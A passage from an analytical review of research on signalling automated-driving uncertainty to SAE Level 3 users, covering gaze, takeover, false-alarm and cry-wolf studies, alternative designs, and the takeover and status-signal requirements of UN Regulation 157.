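The echoes are less well supported than the gaze totals. The first author found them by repeatedly watching a film of heatmaps (coloured patches showing where each group's gaze was concentrated) in slow motion. The film also showed the display designs, so he knew which group he was looking at. He discussed his observations with the team, but the paper gives no count of the glances.

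The same caution applies to the claim that the bars made interruptions more effective. The combination group looked at the video for 22 seconds less than the interruption group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the heatmaps, the combination group turned to the road sooner when an interruption began. When the pedestrian appeared near the end, the combination group tended to keep watching the hazard after the video returned, while the interruption group was more likely to glance back at the video.

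Those glances back suggest a practical weakness of using a single threshold. Towards the end of the drive, uncertainty crossed 0.555 several times in quick succession, so the picture kept vanishing and returning. Engineers commonly solve this problem with two thresholds. The car could, for example, interrupt the film at 0.55 and bring it back only when uncertainty has dropped below 0.40. The commuter would then get one longer break instead of several short ones, and she would not be drawn back to the film while the pedestrian was still at the kerb.

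### Why people ignore a suggestion

Gerber and colleagues think the bars failed because they left the decision to the user. Someone enjoying a video has to notice the bars, judge whether the situation is serious and then choose to stop watching, and people judge risk poorly while doing two things at once. Making the decision may also take effort, and an interruption removes that decision. When the bars come just before an interruption, red means that the video is about to be interrupted, rather than that the user might want to look up.

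This account fits the results, but the experiment did not test it, because the researchers did not measure the effort of deciding. They recorded skin conductance and heart activity, which might have given some indication of that effort, but their paper covers only gaze. People may also have learned that ignoring the bars had no consequences, since nothing went wrong in the film whatever colour the bars were.

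The heartbeat display, which was also only a suggestion, did get people to look up. Several differences could explain this. The heartbeat changed in a few clear steps, with a flash at each rise, while the bars rose and fell constantly during a city drive. A letter search is easier to put down than a film, and the experimenter's repeated questions about trust gave people a reason to check the display. The conditions for a user alone in a car on the way home are closer to those in which people ignored the bars.

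### What the interruptions cost, and what they achieved

People did not seem to mind the interruptions. On a usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, the median was about 56 in every group. In a quiz on the 13 documentaries, the median number of wrong answers was one in the video-only group and two in the others. Neither difference was significant. Gerber and colleagues conclude that designers should not be afraid to interrupt. But the sound kept playing, so participants could follow much of a documentary without the picture, and they used the system for only 15 minutes. Drivers who lose the picture every few minutes on every commute might be less patient.

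It is less clear what the extra attention achieved. Gerber and colleagues had added round signs with a white X to the film to give participants a reason to look at the road. They told participants to press a button whenever they saw a sign, and to put this ahead of the video. The groups that watched the road more did not spot significantly more signs. (The paper prints identical test results for the share of signs spotted and for reaction time, so one may be a copying error.) The researchers did not intend the signs to measure situation awareness, but one might still have expected two extra minutes of watching the road to make some difference.

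The signs also required everyone to monitor the road, which SAE does not require at Level 3. Users without that duty might watch the video for even longer and be less sure what to do when told to check the environment. The gaze figures are also somewhat uncertain because the video window was transparent, and the camera could not distinguish looking at the video from looking through it at the car ahead.

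Nobody in the experiment had to take over during the drive, so it did not measure reaction times or distances to obstacles. The idea that people who alternate between a video and the road take over more safely is therefore only a plausible guess based on other experiments.

The design also cannot show whether the timing of the interruptions mattered. Gerber and colleagues left out McFarlane's scheduled type because it is unrelated to uncertainty, but for that reason it would have been a useful comparison. If pausing the film every two minutes had the same effect, a car could keep its user alert without estimating its uncertainty, though it would not direct the user's attention to the moments when a takeover was most likely.

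### Light at the edge of vision

Peripheral signals are meant to reach busy users without drawing their attention from what they are doing. In 2019, Alexander Kunze and his colleagues followed up the heartbeat display with a peripheral display that added vibration at the highest level of uncertainty. According to Krüger and colleagues (2020), in *Feeling Uncertain*, people in a simulator found it significantly less effortful than a display they had to look at directly. They also distributed their attention more appropriately and took over better. The combination of lower workload and better driving is encouraging, but the vibration came exactly when a takeover was most likely, so it may explain much of the benefit.

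Huang, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Designing Transparency for Automated Driving*, tested coloured light in more detail. Their 54 participants, mostly students in Shenzhen with about two years' driving experience, looked for numbers in a grid while a simulated car drove through fog, rain, roadworks and unlit junctions. The light turned from green to yellow to red as the system became less certain. Depending on the participant, it stayed constant, flashed, or slowly brightened and dimmed. Whenever the light was red, half of the participants also got a short text giving the reason, such as "Dense fog area, visibility too low". The study does not give an SAE level, but the participants' role was much like a Level 3 user's.

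In two of the eight situations, the car asked participants to take over with only 3 seconds' notice. In one of these, a stopped vehicle appeared 33 metres ahead in dense fog, which implies a speed of about 40 km/h. Whether the light was constant, flashing or breathing made no significant difference to reaction time, braking, time to collision or lane keeping, and it did not affect how much participants looked at the road. Flashing and breathing lights made the drive feel more demanding than a constant light did, and the breathing light raised skin conductance, a sign of arousal.

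Huang and colleagues recommend a breathing light where safety comes first, but the driving results do not support this, because greater arousal did not help drivers take over.

The text had more effect. People who got it reacted faster and kept a longer minimum time to collision, and some took over before the request came. However, they also wandered more within the lane and found the system less useful and less acceptable. The reason given in the text may have helped them prepare, or the message may have worked as a second alarm, whatever it said. A control group shown a meaningless message would have helped separate these explanations. There was also no group without the light, so it is unclear whether the light helped at all. The driving tests include more observations than there were participants, so repeated takeovers by the same person appear to be counted as independent.

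### Sounds and vibrations

Sound and vibration can reach someone who is watching a film. *Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving* (Peintner et al., 2023) compared visual, audible and vibrating signals of the car's confidence with one another and with drives that had no signal. In virtual reality tests with 34 people, sound and vibration improved trust, sense of safety and experience of the drive. People also engaged less in their other task when the car communicated its confidence in critical situations. The results on trust, safety and experience are participants' opinions, and feeling safer is not necessarily desirable in someone who may have to take over. The study also describes the participant as a "cooperator" with the car, a role SAE does not define.

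Preferences vary between studies. Participants in the study by Faltaous and colleagues wanted a non-visual signal because their eyes were already busy, but they also considered a visual signal the least annoying for long journeys. The researchers recommend keeping sound and vibration for takeover requests. A user who feels the seat vibrate would then know that it means only "drive". The drawback is that the uncertainty signal has to rely on vision, the sense that a film occupies most.

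A vibrating seat can also convey changes in uncertainty. In a 2018 study by Kunze's team, which Krüger and colleagues summarise, people understood vibrations that signalled rising uncertainty more easily than those that signalled falling uncertainty. Participants preferred changes in strength and rhythm. The study collected only opinions. The difference in understanding may not matter much for a fallback-ready user, because she needs to know when uncertainty rises, and the vibration can stop when the danger has passed.

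Krüger and colleagues used a belt with 16 small motors. It vibrated on the side from which another vehicle was approaching, starting when the time to collision fell below nine seconds and getting stronger as that time approached zero. If the car could not determine which lane the other vehicle was in, the vibration moved back and forth across the possible directions to convey this uncertainty.

Fourteen people, 13 of them men, drove manually in a simulator at about 120 km/h through a foggy tunnel with 33 metres of visibility. Their minimum time to collision averaged 2.59 seconds with the vague signal and 1.24 seconds without it. With the signal, they also looked in the mirrors more when a vehicle approached from behind. In rain that hardly affected their own view, the signal did not significantly change where they looked.

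This apparently large improvement is weak evidence for the value of communicating uncertainty, because the vague signal also warned drivers earlier. Without it, the belt gave no signal until the other vehicle was within 33 metres, which is about 3 seconds before a collision for a vehicle ahead travelling at 80 km/h. The vague signal started at nine seconds, when the same vehicle was 100 metres away. The six extra seconds of warning alone could explain why drivers kept further from a crash. A precise signal at nine seconds did better still, with an average of 3.92 seconds.

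The participants drove throughout, with their hands on the wheel and no other task, so they were not in the role of a Level 3 user. But users in a Level 3 vehicle can also feel a direction without looking for it. A vibration on the left side of the seat could indicate where the commuter should look first, and she would not need to take her eyes off the road to read it.

### One signal or several

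Most of these signals show one overall level of uncertainty. Kunze and colleagues designed separate windscreen graphics for steering and speed because people tend to trust or distrust several functions as a whole, so doubt about one can spread to others that work well. Separate signals could help the commuter judge each function on its own.

It is less clear what she would do with the extra detail. A Level 3 takeover request hands her the whole driving task, so she has to be ready to brake as well as steer. Knowing which function is in doubt might help her decide what to look at first, but she would also have to interpret two signals while following a film. Separate signals would make more sense if the car could hand over only the steering, a possibility that Kunze and colleagues raise for future research.

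A display can also show what the software detects. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025), 50 people watched videos of drives through Ulm, one each morning and evening for three days. Software coloured vehicles blue, pedestrians and cyclists red, and signs yellow, and placed icons above pedestrians to show whether it predicted they would cross. The display had no uncertainty score, but viewers could see the uncertainty in the software's mistakes, such as a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian or an outline that did not fit.

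Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, and participants also felt safer. Their ratings of their own situation awareness did not change. Every participant had the overlays, so it is unclear whether seeing the system's mistakes built trust or whether trust would have risen just as much without the overlays. It is also unclear whether trust should have risen, since the software was no better on the third day than on the first.

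Jansen and colleagues chose to study passengers at Levels 4 and 5, who cannot intervene. A passenger with nothing else to watch can look for a badly fitting outline on the display, but a fallback-ready user would have to look away from a film or whatever else she is doing to see it.

### Looking, driving and having an opinion

The experiments are hard to compare because they measured different things in people with different roles.

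| Work | Signal | What it measured | Level 3 role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerber and colleagues | Coloured bars, interrupted video | Gaze, opinion, recall of the video | Yes, with an added duty to spot signs |
| Faltaous and colleagues | Strip of coloured light | Opinion | Partly; had to catch errors |
| Kunze and colleagues | Graphics over the road | Sorting of pictures, opinion | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Coloured light, text | Gaze, takeovers, arousal, opinion | Similar; level not stated |
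| Peintner and colleagues | Light, sound or vibration | Opinion, use of the other task | Not stated |
| Krüger and colleagues | Vibrating belt | Gaze, manual driving, opinion | No |
| Jansen and colleagues | Overlays on detected objects | Opinion | No, passengers |

Users' opinions are a poor substitute for the other measures. Gerber and colleagues' participants rated all four designs as equally usable, although two of the designs changed where people looked and one had no effect. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, text sped up takeovers but made people like the system less. A carmaker that chose its signal by asking customers could easily choose one that they like but ignore.

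## Whether a user who need not watch the road should be told

The signals that did most to make people look up were the ones that took their video away. Level 3 promises its user that she may watch the video, so a carmaker needs a good reason to interrupt it. The safety argument for telling her about the system's uncertainty has four premises:

1. Some takeovers come at short notice, and people handle these badly.
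2. The system can often foresee that a takeover is becoming likely before it can determine that one is necessary.
3. A user who knows this prepares, and a prepared user takes over more safely.
4. The gain in safety is worth more than the signal costs in attention, comfort and side effects.

A critic of the first premise can reply that short notice is a design choice. The carmaker decides how fast and in what weather the car may travel, and how early it requests a takeover. If seven seconds is too little, the carmaker can make the car request a takeover sooner or drive more slowly. On this view, an uncertainty signal makes the user compensate for a weakness of the car.

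That reply works for limits the car can predict, such as the end of a motorway, but not for the road spray in the commuter's example, which might have cleared. The argument for the signal therefore depends on takeovers like hers, in which the system's uncertainty increases gradually.

### How many warnings come before a takeover

The second premise is vulnerable because takeovers are rare, and even a good monitor of a rare event is usually wrong when it raises an alarm. Take a car that needs its user in one out of every 600 one-minute windows, or once in ten hours of automated driving. Its monitor warns in 90 per cent of the windows that lead to a takeover and in 5 per cent of the others, which is better than the failure predictors tested on BMW's cars. Over 100 hours, the rounded numbers are:

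| | Takeover follows | No takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 | 300 | 309 |
| No warning | 1 | 5,690 | 5,691 |
| Total | 10 | 5,990 | 6,000 |

Only 9 of the 309 warnings, about 3 per cent, come before a takeover. The user gets three warnings an hour and has to sit through about 33 empty ones for each that matters. In general, if *b* is the share of windows that lead to a takeover, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

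share of warnings followed by a takeover = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Better detection hardly helps, because even if a monitor caught all ten takeovers, only 3.2 per cent of its warnings would be correct. To make half of the warnings correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.15 per cent.

Even so, a warning that is followed by a takeover only 3 per cent of the time is informative. The chance of a takeover in an average minute is 0.17 per cent, so a takeover is about 17 times as likely after a warning. After a minute without a warning, the chance is about 1 in 5,700. A warning with no takeover after it is not necessarily a mistake, because under Gerber and colleagues' definition, high uncertainty leads to a request only if the situation gets worse, and often it won't.

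A 3 per cent chance of a takeover justifies a glance. If the user looks up for ten seconds at each warning, she spends about 52 minutes of the 100 hours doing so, less than 1 per cent of the time. If the car instead stops her film for a full minute each time, she loses about five hours. A warning is worth giving when the chance of a takeover times the benefit of being prepared exceeds the inconvenience of the warning, so here the benefit must be at least 34 times the inconvenience. Avoiding even a small risk of a motorway crash could easily be worth 34 glances.

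The carmaker can also restrict the signal to bad conditions. If one minute in 20 of heavy spray led to a takeover, about half of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. That estimate is optimistic, since false alarms would probably be more common in spray too, but it shows how much more reliable the signal could be if it stayed off on easy roads.

### The cry-wolf effect

All of this assumes that the user keeps looking up, but the third premise is that people respond less to a warning after repeated false alarms. Shlomo Breznitz demonstrated this "cry-wolf effect" in experiments published in 1984. Participants were told that they would get an electric shock in three minutes, and while they waited they could pay to weaken it by pressing a pedal. The experimenter then cancelled the shock. When this happened again, participants were less likely to press the pedal, pressed it fewer times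 and started later. Breznitz also argued that a genuine alarm restores the response.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019) looked for the same pattern in automated driving in *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*. Forty-one people in a Munich simulator played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a handheld tablet while the car drove itself. Twelve seconds before each of five zebra crossings, a gong sounded, a yellow icon appeared and a voice said "Please monitor". A parked lorry or a bus stop hid the pavement. Nothing happened at three of the crossings. At the other two, pedestrians stepped out seven seconds after the alert, and the car requested a takeover and switched off the automation, leaving five seconds to brake.

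All the participants looked up after every monitoring request, on average within 0.7 seconds. Their hands and feet were less obedient. The researchers compared people at the third crossing according to what had happened at the first two:

| Experience at the first two crossings | Prepared their hands | Prepared their feet |
|---|---|---|
| Two takeovers | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| No takeover | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 |

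These groups are tiny, but the direction of the result agrees with Breznitz. Some people also went back to their game before the monitoring request had ended. Preparation seemed to speed up braking. At the second takeover, people with a foot over the brake pedal braked after 1.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.0 seconds for people whose feet were far from the pedals. But participants chose how much to prepare, so the quicker ones may simply have been more alert.

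In that experiment, two out of five monitoring requests led to a takeover, compared with about one in 34 in the worked example. No participant in Munich had more than two consecutive requests without a takeover before the crossings that the researchers analysed, and the participants probably expected a takeover sooner or later. Zhang and colleagues think the decline would be steeper on a long drive, and that users tired of needless requests might switch the function off.

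A false alarm comes from a detection error, whereas an unnecessary alarm has a real cause that goes away, such as a pedestrian who waits at the kerb and then decides not to cross. In a 2007 study of collision warnings by Lees and Lee, described by Zhang and colleagues, drivers braked more often and slowed down more after unnecessary alarms than after false ones, apparently because they could understand the unnecessary ones. This is somewhat reassuring about warnings given in visible spray, which are unnecessary in this sense. But a warning caused by a classifier's uncertainty about a tarpaulin behind the barrier would look false to anyone who glanced up, even if the software had computed that uncertainty correctly.

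### When the information is wrong

A well-timed signal can also give the wrong reason. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, put 30 people in a simulated Level 3 car with a small humanoid robot that announced upcoming events and requested takeovers. Everything the robot said was true for half of the participants, while one in three of its statements was wrong for the other half.

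People with the unreliable robot took 2.45 seconds to switch off the automation after the request, compared with 1.54 seconds for the others. Taylor and colleagues suggest that these participants had to check the road against what they had heard. At 130 km/h, the car would travel another 33 metres in the extra 0.9 seconds.

The researchers also varied how much the robot explained. In the first drive it always gave its reasons, and in the second it gave only the basic message unless the participant asked for more. People complied less often with the unreliable robot than with the reliable one when the messages were brief, but not when the robot gave full explanations. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the explanations kept people from noticing how unreliable the robot was.

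The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Participants ignored only 9 of 240 takeover requests, they knew they were free to do so, and the car avoided the obstacle by itself if they did. The drives were also in a fixed order, so people may have complied less in the second drive because they had learned by then that the robot was often wrong. The delay is better evidence, and it is directly relevant to uncertainty signals that give a reason. A message such as "Dense fog" helps a user who looks up and sees fog, but if the cause is really a dirty camera lens, she will spend her first second looking for fog.

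### Errors the system does not notice

A monitor gives no warning about a lorry that the system has confidently missed. The second premise is only that systems can "often" foresee a takeover, so such cases do not refute the argument, but they may be among the most dangerous.

TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022) describes a test-track study with DEKRA that preceded the e-mail experiment. Thirty-six people rode in an apparently automated car. One group did a visually demanding task on a tablet, and the other watched the drive and intervened when they thought it necessary. After several uneventful laps, the car, without warning, drove over the line at a stop sign, drifted into the oncoming lane, or swerved round an obstacle that was not there. Depending on the situation, 58 to 89 per cent of takeovers failed in the tablet group, compared with 24 to 61 per cent in the group watching the drive.

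A needless takeover request in the same study did little harm, because both groups took over successfully. False alarms evidently do harm mainly when they are repeated, but a missing alarm is dangerous even once. Many of the people who were watching the road still failed to take the right action in time, so getting a user to look up may not be enough.

An uncertainty display might make silent failures worse. The participants in Helldin's experiment who had a display spent longer looking away from the road, which is sensible while a low reading is correct. If it is low because the system has missed a lorry, the user has been reassured at the worst moment. Whether the display still helps overall depends on how common such cases are. Let *s* be the share of dangerous events that are silent. If the display lowers the chance of a crash by *x* in the other events and raises it by *y* in the silent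 ones, it helps as long as

(1 − *s*)*x* > *sy*

If the benefit is 10 percentage points and the harm is 5, the display is worth having unless more than two-thirds of dangerous events are silent. The value of *y* is a guess, and the heartbeat experiment cannot provide it because the heartbeat never stayed calm before a danger.

Designers can reduce the harm by leaving out any signal that the road is safe. A light could come on when uncertainty rises and otherwise stay dark. Users may still learn to read the dark light as "all clear", but the carmaker will not have told them the road is safe.

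### Showing what the car detects

Another approach is to display the system's picture of the road, so that the user can spot what is missing from it. *From Awareness to Intent* tested this in a moving simulator with 48 drivers, who had to watch the road throughout because the experiment simulated Level 2 driving. On a projected display, one group saw coloured boxes round the objects the system had detected, a second saw the car's planned path as a green line, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Each driver met six silent failures, such as a pedestrian with no box round them or a green line running through a construction zone.

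Drivers with the boxes rated their situation awareness 0.6 points higher, on a scale up to 7, than drivers without any display. The boxes and the line together improved awareness less than the boxes alone, perhaps because they cluttered the view. About 85 per cent of takeovers succeeded, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on success. The displays were linked to success indirectly: drivers with a display reported more awareness, and drivers who reported more awareness succeeded more often. But drivers filled in the questionnaire after each event, so having just braked in time to avoid a pedestrian may have led them to rate their awareness higher.

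The green line raised trust by 16 points, and by 21 when combined with the boxes, in ratings that averaged 46. The system failed in all six test events, so the added trust was misplaced. Showing people a car's planned action can evidently make them trust the car more even when that action is wrong.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) also used silent failures at Level 2. In every automated trial the car headed for a collision with a motorcycle, and participants were told beforehand that it might make such errors and that they needed to intervene. Neither experiment fits a Level 3 user who is watching a film. She would have to be looking at the road to notice that a box is missing, and then she might see the pedestrian anyway.

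### Teaching users the limits

If the car cannot report an error, the user might still recognise the kind of place where errors happen. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated Level 3 car that could not handle bends with a radius below 230 metres or visibility below 40 metres. All 45 participants read a manual that listed these limits among several others, then made 13 short drives, 8 of which included a takeover request.

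One group heard only "Take over!" A second group also heard the cause, such as "Thick fog, take over!" A third group heard the cause too and, after switching the automation back on, was told that the system has difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles when visibility is 40 metres or less. On the fourteenth drive, the car came to a sharp bend in clear weather and the automation switched off without a takeover request. Anyone who did nothing hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later.

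| | "Take over!" | Cause | Cause and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score in a test of the limits (out of 13) | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Took over before the automation switched off | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Collided | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

This is a large effect for a few sentences of spoken explanation, given when the user had time to listen. The "Take over!" group had read the same manual, so reading about the limits once was evidently not enough.

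However, the participants had no non-driving activity. They could see the bend coming, and a road sign gave its radius. Matsuo and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to users who are busy with something else. The car also had only two limits that mattered, and the participants had met one or the other eight times within the session. A real system's limits are harder to explain in a sentence, and its owner may go weeks without a reminder of them. Teaching users about the limits still looks useful alongside an uncertainty signal, since a user who knows that spray is a problem will understand sooner why the light has come on.

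### Bringing Level 2 back

The fourth premise concerns the drawbacks of telling the user, and the most serious may be that it undermines Level 3 itself. SAE asks the fallback-ready user to be receptive, like someone who will hear a fire alarm. The spoken message "Please monitor" is a request to do what a Level 2 driver does. If it plays three times an hour, she has a Level 3 car with spells of Level 2, and she has to keep track of which level she is in.

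The signal could also shift blame to the user. Say the commuter's display turned amber at 17:27, she kept watching her film, and the car hit a lorry at 17:30. The manufacturer could point to a record showing that the car had alerted her, although it had never asked her to drive. The light might have barely improved her chance of preventing the crash. The people who watched their videos beside red bars were not being reckless, and designers know that many users will do the same.

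One test is whether the car would be safe enough if every user ignored the uncertainty signal. If it would, the signal is an extra, and a user who misses it has not neglected any duty. If the car is acceptably safe only when users look up in response, the manufacturer is relying on them to monitor the road, and calling the car Level 3 is misleading. A manufacturer that provides the signal as an extra should say so in the manual and keep the takeover request as the only thing that obliges the user to act.

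People may watch the road even when they need not. For *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues drove eight Dutch driving assessors through real traffic jams in November 2024. The assessors sat in the back of a Renault, behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road, while a hidden driver in the front acted as the automation. They kept scanning the traffic and took control 43 times without a request. The researchers conclude that safe use of a Level 3 system requires active monitoring, which blurs the boundary with Level 2. But the assessors were professional examiners, and the researchers had told them that their main task was to monitor the system and asked them to describe aloud what they saw, so their monitoring is unsurprising.

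### Two criticisms of the SAE definition

Gerber, Schroeter and Ho (2023), in *A human factors perspective on how to keep SAE Level 3*, accept that the user should do more than SAE asks. They interviewed 15 experts from universities, research centres and carmakers. They criticise SAE for requiring people to be fallback-ready without defining that state or how a person gets into it.

The experts wanted the user to stay in the same physical and sensory state as an ordinary driver, which presumably rules out a reclined seat or noise-cancelling headphones. To keep her mind, alertness and motivation in an appropriate state, they also recommended limiting non-driving activities to the car's own entertainment system, which can restrict or interrupt them when the situation calls for it. In their later gaze study, Gerber and Schroeter's team conclude that the user should maintain situation awareness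 until automation no longer needs safety-critical handovers.

This is expert opinion, and it admittedly gives up part of what Level 3 offers. But it is more realistic about the human side than a definition that only calls the user "receptive". Interrupting users at the right moment is also less demanding than requiring them to monitor constantly.

In a 2019 article, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan found a different fault in the 2016 edition of J3016. As they read it, the car requests a takeover, waits for a set time and then switches the automation off even if the user has not responded, which could leave nobody driving. They compared this with a car that keeps the automation on until it has confirmed that the user is driving, and tries to reach a stable stop if the user does not take over.

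Let *P* be the probability that the user takes over, *a* the benefit when she does, *b* the benefit when the car performs the fallback, and *c* the cost when nobody is in control. The expected values are:

- automation switches off regardless: *aP* − *c*(1 − *P*)
- automation waits for the user: *aP* + *b*(1 − *P*)

The second is larger by (*b* + *c*)(1 − *P*), so it is better whenever some users fail to respond. This result follows almost directly from counting an uncontrolled car as a loss. A car that waits for the user goes beyond Level 3 as Inagaki and Sheridan understood it, because it performs the fallback itself, but it is not Level 4, because the user is still expected to respond. They concluded that SAE had left out a level, and proposed either adding one or revising Level 3. The 2021 edition partly addresses their concern with its "failure mitigation strategy", though it treats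 this as separate from the automated driving system.

They also considered a car that brakes gently when it issues the takeover request. The braking gives the user more time and lets her feel that something has changed. They found that if the car can perform its own fallback, raising the chance of a takeover helps only if *a* is greater than *b*. Otherwise the braking encourages the user to take over when the car would have done better.

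The same reasoning extends to an uncertainty signal. If the signal raises the probability of a takeover from *P* to *P*′ and its benefit from *a* to *a*′, the overall change is

(*P*′ − *P*)(*a* − *b*) + *P*′(*a*′ − *a*)

The first term is the value of getting more people to take over, and it becomes negative once the car's own fallback is better than an unprepared driver. The second term is the value of having them take over better. Most people respond to a takeover request, so most of the signal's value probably comes from the second term. Gerber and colleagues want to raise *a*, and Inagaki and Sheridan want the car to supply *b*. If engineers can make *b* larger than even a prepared user's *a*′, there is no safety reason to ask the user to take over.

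### What could replace the signal

When the system can predict a takeover, an early request can be enough, as it was for the drivers in Pipkorn and colleagues' test-track study. If there is even more time, the car can split the request into stages. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested this at motorway exits with 32 people in a simulator. The staged version first gave information, then a warning, and finally a command to take over.

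Compared with a single request, the stages led people to look at the road and respond faster, and people reported more trust and less mental workload. Those who waited for the final command before responding were among those who benefited most, so the earlier stages apparently helped even when people did not act on them immediately. However, an exit is a fixed point on a map, so the first stage is never a false alarm. If the car used the same first stage for spray that might clear, it would in effect be an uncertainty signal and would produce the same false alarms.

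The monitoring request at the zebra crossings lies between the two. It depended on the type of place, so the car did not need to estimate its own confidence. In the original analysis of that experiment, Lu and colleagues found that adding monitoring requests to takeover requests shortened response times and lengthened the minimum time to collision. A carmaker could issue similar requests at motorway junctions, where a map shows that trouble is more likely, but requests based on location would not help with a camera that is slowly getting dirty.

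A narrower operational design domain deals with conditions that a sensor can measure. If the commuter's system were limited to dry roads, it would have handed over at 17:25, when the rain began and she could still see well, but she would also have to drive herself on every wet evening. Narrowing the domain only moves its boundary to easier conditions, where a takeover is safer but happens more often.

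The car can also respond to uncertainty by slowing down instead of telling the user. At 130 km/h, an obstacle 253 metres away is 7 seconds ahead. Slowing to 80 km/h increases that to 11.4 seconds and, on a slippery road where the car can brake at 4 m/s², cuts the stopping distance from 163 metres to 62. Slowing down in the spray would therefore have given the commuter more time than most warnings could, whether or not she looked up. The car has to slow gradually, because braking whenever it is uncertain would endanger the traffic behind.

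A better minimal risk manoeuvre helps when the user does not respond. If the car can reliably reach the hard shoulder or an emergency bay, a user who fails to take over faces a delay and perhaps some embarrassment.

| Takeover | What makes an uncertainty signal unnecessary | Use left for the signal |
|---|---|---|
| End of the motorway, mapped roadworks | Early or staged request | None |
| Rain or fog approaching a set limit | Narrower domain | Some, while the trend is unclear |
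| Spray over lane markings, a slowly failing sensor | Slower driving and a stop off the road, where both are possible | The most |
| A deer or a swerving car | No substitute needed; the car must brake | None, as there is no time |
| A lorry the system has missed | None of these alternatives helps | None, as uncertainty stays low |

The commuter's drive through spray belongs in the third row of the table. Slowing to the speed of the lorries would have helped her anywhere on the motorway, but the car can stop off the road only where there is a shoulder. Many bridges and roadworks have none, so the car's only fallback there is to stop in a lane, where drivers behind can barely see through the spray. A prepared user is most valuable on these stretches, which the car can identify from a map.

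## What laws require and what cars tell their users

Between 17:27 and 17:33, the commuter's dashboard showed the same symbol while her car's cameras kept losing the lane markings. A car could behave this way and still comply with the main international rule for Level 3, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). The regulation covers "automated lane keeping systems", which drive cars and vans on motorway-type roads without supervision. It requires the system to show the user whether it is on and to request a takeover when it cannot continue. It does not require the system to signal that a takeover is becoming more likely.

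UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It originally limited speed to 60 km/h, but since January 2023 carmakers have been able to seek approval for up to 130 km/h. The Council of the EU listed the regulation among those up for amendment in June 2026, so some details of the 2023 text may have changed.

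### A status signal that must stay constant

While the system drives, it must show the user its status in two ways. One is a symbol, such as a steering wheel with the letter "A". The other must be easy to notice from the corner of the eye, such as a lit section of the steering-wheel rim. This two-part signal must be "constant while the system is in regular operation", and the peripheral part must change colour or start flashing when a takeover request begins.

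A carmaker therefore could not let this light fade from green to amber as uncertainty rises, because a system handling spray is still in regular operation. The regulation does not appear to forbid a separate uncertainty display. But the status light already occupies a good position for a peripheral signal, and two coloured lights close together could confuse people, as the red light did in the study by Faltaous and colleagues.

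The system must also display any failure that stops it from meeting the regulation's requirements. This display gives the user no advance warning of a takeover request, because the same failure triggers the request immediately.

### Planned and unplanned takeovers

The regulation divides the reasons for a takeover into planned and unplanned events. A planned event is one the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit. The system must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before the event if the user never responds. A car that holds 130 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² travels 361 metres before braking and 163 metres while braking. The request must therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit, which is about 14.5 seconds away at a constant 130 km/h.

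Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The commuter's drive involves two of these. The system must issue the request "upon detection", but only when the conditions require a takeover. Markings that vanish for a second and return do not clearly require one, and the regulation has no intermediate stage for when a takeover has only become more likely.

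Once the system issues a request, the steps are as follows:

| Time since the request | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A visual signal with a sound or vibration, and a picture of hands on a steering wheel; videos on the car's own screens stop |
| 4 s at the latest | A more urgent request, including vibration if the car is moving |
| 10 s at the earliest | A minimal risk manoeuvre if the user has not taken over |
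| During the manoeuvre | Hazard lights, and braking that normally stays within 4 m/s² |

After a severe failure of the system or the car, the manoeuvre may begin at once.

The law already requires the interruption that worked best in the experiment by Gerber and colleagues, but only when the car issues a takeover request. The requirement covers only the car's own screens, so a film on the commuter's phone would keep playing.

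### What the ten seconds guarantee

The ten-second period is the shortest time the car must normally wait for the user before it starts to stop by itself. It does not guarantee the user ten seconds before any danger, because an obstacle can appear sooner. The system must then deal with the obstacle, by emergency braking if necessary.

A system approved for 130 km/h must detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in about 4.2 seconds. Braking to a stop at 5 m/s², the deceleration used to calculate the regulation's range figures, takes 130 metres. That leaves about 20 metres, or half a second, for the system to react. The range is long enough for the car to stop, but far too short to give a user ten seconds' notice of a stationary lorry.

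In two experiments on uncertainty signals, the heartbeat study and the Munich study of monitoring requests, the automation switched off as soon as the takeover request sounded. A car that complies with Regulation 157 keeps driving after the request and must avoid the stopped vehicle if it safely can. This gives an unprepared user more protection, so the extra 1.12 seconds of time to collision that the heartbeat display produced could matter less in such a car. But if the user takes over quickly and badly, that protection largely ends when the system switches off.

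### Slowing down as the sensors' range shrinks

The system must continuously check its own detection range and adapt its top speed to that range and to the grip of the road. The regulation's table of minimum ranges gives an idea of the effect:

| Detection range | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 150 m | 130 km/h |
| 90 m | 100 km/h |
| 60 m | 80 km/h |
| 46 m | 60 km/h |

If spray cut the range of the commuter's sensors from 150 metres to 60, a system that applied this table while driving would slow from 130 to 80 km/h. The carmaker must also have a strategy for poor visibility, such as slowing down or handing control to the user.

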